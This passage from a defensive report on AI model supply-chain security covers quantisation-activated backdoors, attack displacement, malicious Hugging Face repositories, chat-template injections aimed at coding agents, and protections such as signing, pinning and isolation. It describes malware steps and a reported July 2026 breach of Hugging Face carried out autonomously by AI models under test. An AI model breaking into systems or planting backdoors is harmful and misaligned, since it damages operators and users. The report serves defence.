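- Some methods need sample text to decide how to round. GGUF's I-quants do, while k-quants can work from the weights alone. Without the uploader's sample text, a tester can't repeat the conversion exactly.
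- Different processors may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. A weight very close to a boundary, such as 0.25 in the example, could then round the other way.

A mismatch therefore does not prove tampering. Accepting any copy whose weights are all within one quantisation step of the original's would miss the QURA attack, which always rounds each weight to one of the two nearest values. An unusual rounding direction does not prove an attack either, because some legitimate tools round selected weights away from the nearest value to improve accuracy.

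Someone who repeats the conversion has their own copy and doesn't need the third party's. The main burden is downloading the original, which for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, compared with roughly 4 to 5 GB at 4 bits. Many people choose quantised copies because their hardware is limited, but a hub or another trusted organisation could repeat popular conversions and publish the results for them.

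Repeating a conversion exposes a dishonest converter but not a malicious original, because a model built to misbehave after rounding will do so whoever rounds it. The only direct test is to run the copy that people will use. *AGENTQ* recommends running the same model at full precision and at each level of quantisation and investigating any differences. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues found that none of the popular hubs tested models this way, and gave hubs similar advice. This comparison should reveal a model that mentions McDonald's in most of its replies, but it could easily miss one that does so only in response to a trigger.

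## Whether attacks have moved elsewhere or become fewer

An attacker who can no longer hide a program in a pickle file can still try custom model code, a chat template or altered weights. Data-only formats therefore reduce the overall risk less if attackers switch to these methods than if they give up.

Displacement, a term from criminology, means that attackers who lose one route switch to another. Narrowing means that fewer attacks succeed overall because the remaining routes are harder to use. Both can happen at once. For example, if every attacker switched to custom model code and failed, displacement would be complete, but harm would still fall.

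A fall in malicious pickles could mean that attacks have moved elsewhere or that there are fewer of them. A rise in attacks through custom model code wouldn't prove that they had moved, because the people behind them may never have used pickles. Finding the same people or tools on a new route soon after they lost the old one would be stronger evidence. To show that attacks had become fewer, researchers would have to count successful attacks by every route and find that the total had fallen relative to the number of models people load.

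### The two arguments

The argument for displacement runs as follows:

1. Attackers want something, such as passwords or mining income, and don't care which file gets it for them.
2. They use the cheapest route that works.
3. Data-only formats close the pickle route but leave others open at about the same cost.
4. Attackers therefore switch routes and do as much harm as before.

The third premise is the weakest. Although a malicious Python file takes no more effort to write than a malicious pickle, and a hub account is free either way, the attacker needs more downloads for each victim if most people who download the model never let the Python file run. Attracting those extra downloads takes effort.

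The argument for narrowing starts from the same difference:

1. An unrestricted pickle runs the attacker's program as soon as someone loads it.
2. The other ways to take over a machine need something more, such as the user's consent, a flaw in the loader, or a person or agent who acts on the model's output.
3. Many users don't meet these conditions.
4. Attackers don't make up for the failures with more attempts or more persuasive ones.
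5. Fewer attacks therefore succeed.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one here. An AI agent built and uploaded the malicious models in the JFrog campaign, so extra attempts are becoming easy to make. The second premise is also less reassuring as more people let agents run commands.

This argument covers only attacks that hijack machines. An attacker who wants a model to give bad advice can alter its weights without anyone's consent, and never needed a pickle file to do so. Someone who wants to mine cryptocurrency has little reason to switch to altering weights.

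### An illustrative calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt with a malicious pickle, and 20% succeed. If data-only formats then block 80 of those attempts and the other 20 succeed at the same rate, 4 pickle attacks succeed. The total number of successful attacks also depends on what the 80 blocked attackers do next.

| Response of the 80 blocked attackers | Successes on the new route | Total successes |
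|---|---|---|
| All give up | 0 | 4 |
| Half switch to a route with 5% success | 2 | 6 |
| All switch to a route with 5% success | 4 | 8 |
| All switch to a route with 20% success | 16 | 20 |

In general, let p be the success rate with pickles, q the success rate on the new route, and r the average number of new attempts for each blocked one. A blocked attempt would have produced p successes on average and now leads to r × q. The number of successful attacks falls whenever

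r × q < p.

If half the attackers switch to a route with a 5% success rate, r × q is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, far below 0.2. At that success rate, attackers would need four new attempts for every blocked one to get back to 20 successes. The share of attempts that the format blocks affects the size of the gain, but not whether there is one.

Some successful attacks do more harm than others, so the comparison should multiply each side by the average harm of a successful attack on that route. Suppose a success on the new route did ten times as much harm as one with a pickle. If half the blocked attackers switched to the route with 5% success, total harm would rise from 20 units to 4 + (2 × 10), or 24, even though fewer attacks succeeded. This could happen if attackers turned from home computers to company servers.

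Nobody has measured p, q or r for real attacks. Separately, PyTorch's restricted reader has lowered p. For users with current software, a data-only format now blocks fewer attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so there are fewer for it to prevent or displace.

### How the routes compare

| Route | What the victim must do, besides loading or using the model | Needs a fixable flaw? | Access gained | Visibility to scanners | Seen in real attacks? |
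|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Nothing, if the reader is unrestricted | No; yes with PyTorch's restricted reader | The machine | Best covered, with misses and many false alarms | Yes |
| Custom model code | Turn on `trust_remote_code` | No | The machine | Poor | Yes |
| Configuration file that triggers code | Usually nothing, but needs affected software | Yes | The machine | Poor | None reported |
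| Chat template with hidden instructions | Run a printed command, or let an agent run commands | No | The output, then possibly the machine | Hub scanners missed known cases; specialised tools find crude ones | Yes |
| Altered tokenizer | Nothing for a wrong answer; let an agent run commands for more | No | The output, then possibly the machine | Poor without the original to compare | None reported |
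| Altered weights, including quantised copies | As for the tokenizer; often a trigger too | No | The output, then possibly the machine | Poor | Demonstrations only |
| Separate script in the repository | Run it by hand | No | The machine | Varies | Yes |

Only the configuration route takes over a machine as easily as an unrestricted pickle, and it depends on flaws that developers can fix. Pluto Security argues that the Transformers flaw it describes, CVE-2026-4372, was more dangerous than an attack that relies on a script, because the victim has "no script to run, and no decision to make". That is true on a vulnerable machine, but the flaw needed an optional package and certain versions, and it stops working when the user updates. Persuasive instructions work on any suitable computer, which may be why the known attackers have relied on persuasion. Real attacks have not used the configuration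 route, but that may change because slow updates keep it open after a fix is released.

### The fake OpenAI privacy filter

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. The publisher copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. It mainly added instructions to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux or macOS.

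The `loader.py` script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then called a function whose name suggested it verified a checksum. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. The attacker could therefore change the command without touching the repository.

That command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights and configured Microsoft Defender to ignore the final program. The script ran the program with system privileges through a scheduled task disguised as the Microsoft Edge updater, then deleted the task. The program collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed without a message.

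The format of the weights made no difference because the malware was in a script that the user ran by hand. HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded on 24 April by an account called `anthfu`, with a nearly identical `loader.py`. Five had "GGUF" in their names, so people looking for a data-only file could have ended up with the malware if they ran the script beside it.

Hugging Face recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, or nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely" inflated in an early version of its report and "almost certainly" inflated in a later version, which includes an analysis of the accounts behind the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had usernames made up of a first name, a last name and digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and digits, and ten fitted neither pattern.

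This is good evidence that the likes were fake, and less direct evidence that the downloads were. But someone who can organise hundreds of fake accounts can also write a program that downloads a file repeatedly, so the download count isn't a credible measure of how many people downloaded the file. Pluto Security nevertheless cites it to show how far even a clumsy attack can spread, which gives too much weight to the attacker's publicity.

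The inflated figures put the repository at the top of a list that people read. Some of those readers may have run the script on Windows, but nobody has published a count. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

### The fake Qwen2 models

The cryptocurrency miners disguised as Qwen2 did exploit the way models load. According to Antipov, Pluto Security traced the campaign to September 2026 and found 31 repositories, from seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The intended victims were people who serve models on GPU servers with Xinference or GPUStack. A tiny test model is good bait because an administrator may load one to check that a new server works.

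The attack worked only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, and it exploited no software flaw. The script in the most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, installed a miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also removed other miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, a connection that let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

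Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could escape a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the host machine. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy from another account was still available.

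By 28 October, the main model accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto Security warns that downloads are not a count of infected servers. The attacker's income is better evidence that the attack worked. Pluto Security estimates that the main wallet received about $5,000 in Pearl, a cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed.

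The wallet received roughly 16 cents per recorded download. That is consistent with a low success rate, but many downloads may have been automatic, and the attacker may have had other wallets or earned more through the reverse shells. The attacker found the campaign worth continuing after the first takedown, so the consent setting did not make the route useless to attackers.

Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the threat. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the Python code would do. The lack of a warning may have reassured some users, since most respondents to Digregorio and colleagues' survey said built-in scanners would make them more comfortable.

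### Signs of a move away from pickle

Reports from 2024 and 2026 describe different methods of attack. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face in 2024. Of these, 95% used PyTorch, which then normally saved weights as pickles, and the rest used Keras. About 20% opened a reverse shell. Most of the prominent campaigns of 2026 instead used scripts, custom model code or chat templates.

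The older group is a poor baseline for criminal activity because security researchers may have made many of its models. Many of them, including goober2, one of the best known, appeared to come from a South Korean research network. If researchers did make them, some of the change is a shift from demonstrations to real attacks, rather than from one attack route to another.

Pickle attacks have also continued. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that contained a 10.2 KB pickle and no real weights. It seems to be the remote-control malware that Ali and Case describe, and both sources report 108 downloads in three days. When the researchers found it on 30 March, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Rapid7, a security company, describes attackers who used Hugging Face to distribute remote-control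 programs in pickle-based `.pth` files.

In March, an attacker used a pickle disguised as Qwen2, and another attack in September used custom model code disguised as Qwen2. Attackers moving from pickles to custom code would produce this pattern, but no public evidence connects the two attacks. The March malware contacted a server on Amazon's cloud in Singapore, while the September campaign used Alibaba's cloud. Qwen2 is also popular enough that unrelated attackers might both imitate it.

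The JFrog campaign comes closer. According to ThreatRoundup, the same attacker used pickles and custom code in one model, then only custom code in the next, five hours later. But the change may have had nothing to do with data-only formats, since dropping the pickles also removed the files that pickle scanners inspect.

The privacy-filter attack is probably the weakest evidence about whether attacks have moved elsewhere, because criminals were persuading people to run programs long before anyone shared models online. HiddenLayer found that one of the attack's servers had also distributed malware linked to a fake package on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code, and thinks the two campaigns may be related. The attackers may have added Hugging Face to the sites they already used.

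The claim that the other routes are harder to use has better support, though this comes more from how the routes work than from counts of victims. The fake Qwen2 models did not affect users who had left `trust_remote_code` off, and the privacy-filter malware did not affect those who downloaded the repository but never ran the script. ThreatRoundup reports that the two template campaigns in the Malspark scan required a person or a coding agent to run a command. An unrestricted pickle would have affected everyone who loaded the model. Most likely, some attackers use other routes and succeed less often per download. The number of attempts they make is unknown, so it is also unknown whether the total has fallen.

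### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. A loader ran code supplied with a dataset, and a template in a dataset's configuration could also run code. From the first compromised machine, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

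Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but did not know which model powered it. Five days after the disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been evaluating them with deliberately reduced safeguards.

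This incident isn't evidence about weight formats, even though the attack avoided pickle weights. The malicious upload was a dataset, so the intrusion would have gone the same way whether the hub's models all used safetensors or all used pickle. The intruders also weren't criminals who had lost an easier route. They attacked the company's servers, not people who download models, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models.

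The two weaknesses resemble custom model code and unsafe templates in model repositories, so the same design mistakes can appear in other software that processes uploads. But they aren't evidence that anyone turned to datasets because safetensors had blocked another method of attack.

### Gaps in the record

Nobody has published a controlled comparison, which would count successful attacks by any route in two similar groups of users, one restricted to data-only weights and one not. A comparison over time can't easily replace it, because too much else changed in the same years. PyTorch restricted pickle loading by default, hubs added scanners, and AI agents made malicious models easier to build and more dangerous to run.

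The number of model repositories on Hugging Face also rose by 55%, judging by the totals from Siddiq and colleagues in January 2026 and Düzgün in November. If the number of malicious models had risen by 30% over the same period, each repository would have been less likely to be malicious, although more people might have been attacked. It would be better to compare attacks with the number of times people load models, but download counts are a poor measure of this, as the privacy-filter case shows.

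Totals for "malware on Hugging Face" can also include malware unrelated to models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers advertised fake video game cheats through 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which host small web applications, and 1,559 GitHub repositories. One of the installers contained a program that steals information from Windows computers. Adding those Spaces to a yearly count would make attacks appear to rise enormously, even though none of the Spaces is a malicious model.

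Scanners detect only what their developers designed them to detect. In 2025, ReversingLabs, another security company, found malicious pickles on Hugging Face that exposed this weakness in the hub's own scanner. Large searches of chat templates began only in 2026, so the first discoveries can't show when the attacks began or whether they are increasing.

Luck and carelessness also affect which attacks become public. The attackers behind the fake Qwen2 models and the JFrog campaign both accidentally exposed details of their work, and the privacy filter was at the top of a public list. An attacker who kept a clean test account and settled for a few hundred downloads could have used the same routes without appearing in the record.

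## Which further protections cover what the format leaves open

Nobody knows how many attackers have switched routes, so a team that uses data-only weights still has to protect the routes that the format leaves open. Six further protections are available, and each supports a different claim:

- A signature shows who signed a set of files and that nobody has changed them since.
- A provenance record states how someone made a file, including the inputs and tools they used. An AI bill of materials is a broader inventory of a model's parts, such as its datasets and licence.
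- Pinning means always requesting one exact version of a repository, so later changes to it have no effect.
- Isolation limits what a malicious program or model can reach.
- A clean scan shows that a file doesn't match the patterns a scanner looks for.
- An allow-list restricts the loader to architectures that its own library already contains.

| Gap | Signature over every file | Provenance record | Pinned version | Isolation | Hub scanning | Built-in architectures only |
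|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom model code | Reveals later tampering | Helps trace the source | Blocks later changes | Limits the damage | Finds known patterns | Blocks it, if the loader's check works |
| Configuration files | Reveals later tampering | Little help | Blocks later changes | Limits the damage | Weak | Helps, with an updated loader |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Reveals later tampering | Identifies the original to compare | Blocks later changes | Limits commands, not wrong answers | Weak | No effect |
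| Weights | Reveals later tampering | May name the training data | Blocks later changes | Limits commands, not wrong answers | Very weak | No effect |
| Third-party conversions | Identifies the converter | Can let others repeat the conversion | Blocks later changes | Limits commands, not wrong answers | Weak | No effect |

### How a signed list of files works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works in five steps:

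1. The publisher's program calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into one list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The user's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the publisher the user expects.
5. It recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

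If an attacker changes one word of the chat template, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest, and the check fails. The attacker can't update the manifest to match, because that would invalidate the signature.

Publishers can manage their own signing keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. To use Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account, and records the signature in a public log. The publisher has no permanent key that could be stolen.

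In step 4, the user has to specify whose signature to accept. IBM, which signs its Granite models this way, tells users to check for one particular IBM address. A user who accepted any valid signature would get little protection, because an impostor can sign a fake model with their own account.

### Why the signature has to cover every file

Many publishers sign only some of their files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when the signature covers the weights but not the templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and checking it before use would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do this.

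The check also has to reject files that aren't listed in the manifest. Exploiting the `None.py` flaw in diffusers required only one additional file, so a program that checked only the listed files would have missed it. IBM instructs users to make sure nobody has added, removed or changed any files.

Even a complete manifest covers only the files in one folder. The Transformers attention flaw let a configuration file fetch code from a second repository, and the first repository's signature would not have covered that code.

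### What a valid signature can't show

Google (2025) recommends checking signatures when a model reaches a hub, before deployment, and before anyone uses it to train another model. Google says users can then trust the model, but this assumes that nobody compromised the systems that trained it. A publisher can also sign a harmful model, deliberately or because someone poisoned the training data.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes two other attacks available to someone who controls a model's storage. The attacker can replace the model with an older version that has a valid signature, perhaps one with a known fault. To prevent this, the user has to specify the expected version as well as the signer. The attacker can also delete the signature, so a program that only warns about a missing signature provides no protection.

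Signatures are most useful when they don't depend on the hub. An intruder who can replace files on a hub may also be able to replace the checksums beside them, but couldn't forge the signature of a publisher who keeps the signing key elsewhere.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes adding the format to Google's Kaggle hub. IBM still calls its signing feature experimental.

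A "Signed" badge can mislead users about who made a model. NVIDIA illustrates its badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but Meta's signature would be better evidence that the weights are the ones Meta released.

Users mostly have to check signatures themselves. For an NGC model, they install a separate tool, download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. In July 2026 Kliukovkin found that people still had to check signatures manually when servers downloaded models. Red Hat sells software that can check a model's signature on Kubernetes before the model starts, but administrators have to turn it on for each group of models.

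Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July. The check should add little time if the hash is calculated during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests, a 140 GB model took 37 minutes to download, and hashing it at the same time added less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards increased the total to 57 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file again. The tests did not include the time needed to check the signature itself, which doesn't depend on the model's size.

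### Provenance records for conversions

Like a checksum, a signature on the original weights can't verify a quantised copy. The converter can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored copy.

Provenance records can help because they give other people the information they need to repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai want converters to sign a record of:

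- the hash of the original weights
- the rounding method used for each tensor
- any calibration data, which some methods use to decide how to round
- the software version, compiler settings and type of processor
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

They examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None recorded enough to meet their standard. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the compiler settings and processor. But publishers could have put these details in the model's description, and only 19 even gave the version of llama.cpp they had used.

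Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. The two most important missing details were a compiler setting, which determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the exact mix of rounding methods for some models. With both, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, and five of eight on Arm processors.

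Popular conversions are often reproducible, but an outsider has to guess how the publisher made them. Publishers could reduce the guesswork by using a compiler setting that isn't llama.cpp's default. It gave identical results on every platform the researchers tested and increased perplexity by only 0.06%.

Accepting a near match would be unsafe. The researchers' statistical test could miss random changes affecting up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. It also missed a targeted edit to the table that represents the model's vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues installed a backdoor by changing only seven neurons.

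Provenance records have limits in ordinary software too. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. The first malicious releases came from the project's release system and had valid provenance records. Later ones were uploaded with a leaked access token and had none. The records helped investigators work out what had happened, but a user who required a valid record would still have installed the first malicious releases.

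### AI bills of materials in practice

A bill of materials can list the datasets, licence and source code a model is supposed to have. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The bills scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness.

Nearly all the points came from basic details such as the model's name and download address. Only 39% listed a dataset, 59% linked to a source code repository, and 73% included a licence. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

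The program that generated the documents may have caused some of the gaps. It recorded no intended use for any of the models, although many publishers describe one. Even a complete document would not prove that a model is safe, since it repeats the publisher's claims. The fields in the study also omit what matters most for conversions, such as the quantisation tool and its settings.

### Pinning an exact version

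Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which keeps every earlier version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) explains that users can choose a version with the `revision` setting when they load a model. The safest value is the full commit hash, a long code that identifies one exact version. A branch name such as `main` doesn't pin the model to one version, because it refers to whatever is newest.

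*LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats failing to specify a model's version as a programming fault, because the model's behaviour can then change without any change to the user's code. Pinning the model to a specific commit also takes little effort and defends against a hijacked account. If an attacker uploads a malicious version, a program that requests an earlier commit won't load it.

Pinning a model to one version keeps out later malicious changes but preserves any already in that version, as the Mir2k models show. A user who pinned the 24 November version would have avoided the malicious template of 26 November, but would still have had the hidden Windows program. A user who first pinned the model on 27 November would have kept the template even if the attacker later removed it.

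Pinning the model repository doesn't pin code that comes from another repository, and it doesn't detect changes to files already on the user's machine. Hugging Face's download tool has a command for detecting such changes. The contributor who proposed it, hanouticelina, explains that it compares the files in the cache with the hub's checksums. It can reveal a poisoned cache, but not a hub that supplies malicious files with matching checksums.

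### Isolation and what it leaves

Isolation limits the damage from an attack even when nobody recognises it. A team can download a model on one machine and load it on another that has no passwords, access tokens or internet connection. If custom code or a flaw in the loader then runs an attacker's program, there is little for the program to steal and no connection for sending out stolen data.

The machine that loads the model should have no outgoing connections, or connections only to a few internal services. Blocking only unfamiliar websites is not enough, because malware can send stolen data to Hugging Face itself, as the credential stealer in the JFrog campaign did. Setting the Hugging Face library to "offline mode" is also not enough, because an attacker's program can ignore the library's settings.

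Containers provide some isolation, but one version of the fake Qwen2 malware could escape from them. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier for a model from an unknown publisher. The host server should also have few valuable credentials, because the July 2026 intruders at Hugging Face took control of the server hosting the first machine they entered.

Isolation can't make a model's answers correct. A model on an isolated machine can still give false medical information or write code with a security hole, and the harm occurs when someone uses the answer.

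An agent needs further limits because it must have some access to do useful work. The most effective limit is to give it only the tools its task requires. A rule that let the browser contact only the shop and its payment service would have stopped the theft of card details in Fogel and colleagues' mock shop. Requiring a person to approve commands would have made the Mir2k and timdedid attacks harder.

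Such rules would not have stopped the researchers' coding agent from adding a link to a malicious script, because editing the web page was its job. Only a review of the agent's work could have caught the link.

### What hub scanners inspect now

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site scans every file for malware each time a publisher changes the repository. Besides the pickle scans and outside companies' results, the site searches for accidentally published passwords. A file without a badge may still be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed.

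Other companies are adding similar tools. Cisco has extended ClamAV, a free antivirus program, to detect dangerous code in `.pt` and `.pkl` files. VirusTotal (2025), which runs many antivirus programs on the same file, said it was adding picklescan, safepickle and ModelScan. These additions mostly cover pickle and similar formats, so they give the least help to people who already use safetensors.

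Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code isn't always malicious. That should reduce false alarms. But a clean result means little if the scanner doesn't support the format. Digregorio and colleagues found that unsupported files received a "Safe" label. Scanning is still worthwhile because it is free for users and removes known malware, but it shouldn't be the reason a team trusts a model.

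### Loading only built-in architectures

A team can refuse custom code altogether, most simply by leaving `trust_remote_code` off. A stricter rule rejects any repository that contains Python files or an `auto_map` entry, so that a flaw in the loader's check is less likely to let custom code run.

This rule is a minor inconvenience for most teams, since few repositories contain custom code. People who want the newest designs can wait for the library to add them, or review the publisher's code once and keep using the version they reviewed.

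Updating the library is also one of the most valuable steps, even for a team that never knowingly uses custom code, because Transformers 5.5.0 and diffusers 0.38.0 fixed the known ways a repository could run code after the user had refused it. An allow-list does not stop a bad chat template or backdoored weights, because both work with an ordinary architecture.

### An example: choosing a quantised model

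Suppose a team wants a 4-bit GGUF copy of a well-known chat model with 8 billion parameters. The model will answer questions about the company's documents. The team could check it in this order:

1. Find the developer's hub account through a link on the developer's own website. This rules out most lookalike accounts, including the fake Qwen2 models.
2. Check whether the developer publishes a quantised copy. If so, the team can use it and avoid trusting an unknown converter.
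3. Choose one commit of the repository, record its hash, and check the developer's signature if there is one. The signature rules out tampering after the developer signed the files. The recorded commit rules out later changes to the repository.
4. Update the loading and conversion software. This closes known flaws, but not undiscovered ones.
5. If the developer has no quantised copy, download the original safetensors files and convert them on an isolated machine. This rules out a dishonest converter. If the team has to use a stranger's copy, it should try to reproduce the file, and treat the copy as unverified if it can't.
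6. Compare the tokenizer and chat template inside the GGUF file with the developer's, and check for data after the last tensor. This rules out changes like those in the Mir2k models, provided the developer's own files are clean.
7. Run the quantised copy and the original on the same questions, including some about security and some that the model should refuse. A large difference may reveal an attack that appears only after rounding. A hidden trigger could still escape the test.
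8. Let the model read only the documents it needs, with no terminal and no open internet access. This limits the harm from anything the earlier steps missed.

A team that does its own conversion can skip the comparison with a stranger's file in step 5, the hardest check on the list. After all eight steps, the main remaining danger is a backdoor already in the developer's weights. Backdoor detectors might find it, but a clean result would not rule it out. A backdoored model could give some employees wrong answers, but it would have no direct way to send the documents to an attacker.

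### Comparison with official guidance

National cyber agencies in eight countries support joint guidance on AI supply chains, first published in October 2025. The March 2026 revision advises organisations to use data-only weight formats or restricted loading, obtain models from reputable sources, check hashes and signatures, and keep a register of approved versions. It also recommends scanning, bills of materials, repeated testing and monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

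The agencies acknowledge that a checksum or signature can't reveal changes made before publication. Their guidance also covers subjects that a file check doesn't, such as hardware, contracts and the leakage of training data. But it doesn't discuss chat templates, tokenizers or the `trust_remote_code` setting, so an organisation could follow it closely and still overlook the methods behind several attacks in 2026.

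The agencies suggest that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model can disrupt malware and some kinds of poisoning, but this advice needs particular caution. It may work for malware hidden in the digits of the weights, but the "Sleeper Agents" backdoors survived fine-tuning. Quantisation, a common form of compression, can also activate a backdoor that the original model does not show, so a team that compresses a model for safety has to test the compressed copy as well.

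Asking for bills of materials is sensible, but Erfan and colleagues' results suggest that many publishers can't yet supply useful ones. Organisations with large contracts may be able to demand better records, but someone who downloads a free model usually can't.

### What a small team can do

The guidance is written for governments and large organisations, and a team of three people can't reproduce every conversion or investigate every training dataset. Even a simplified version of the list takes time, and people who find it too demanding may ignore all of it.

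Small teams don't need all of it to avoid the known attacks. The campaigns of 2026 against people who downloaded models relied on pickles, custom code, separate scripts, or commands that the model produced. Four habits would have blocked them:

- Set the loader to accept only data-only weights.
- Leave `trust_remote_code` off and keep the loading software up to date.
- Never run a script that comes with a model.
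- Don't let a newly downloaded model run commands without approval.

These habits take minutes to adopt and need no specialist tools. Pinning a commit takes only slightly more effort and protects against a stolen publisher account. The known campaigns did not use stolen accounts, but future ones might. Removing unnecessary passwords from the machine takes longer, but it also protects against undiscovered flaws.

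Checking signatures is quick when a publisher provides them, but few do. Reproducing conversions and searching for backdoors take much more work. A small team with only a few hours should spend most of them restricting what its agents can do, because those limits still apply if every check on the files misses a problem.
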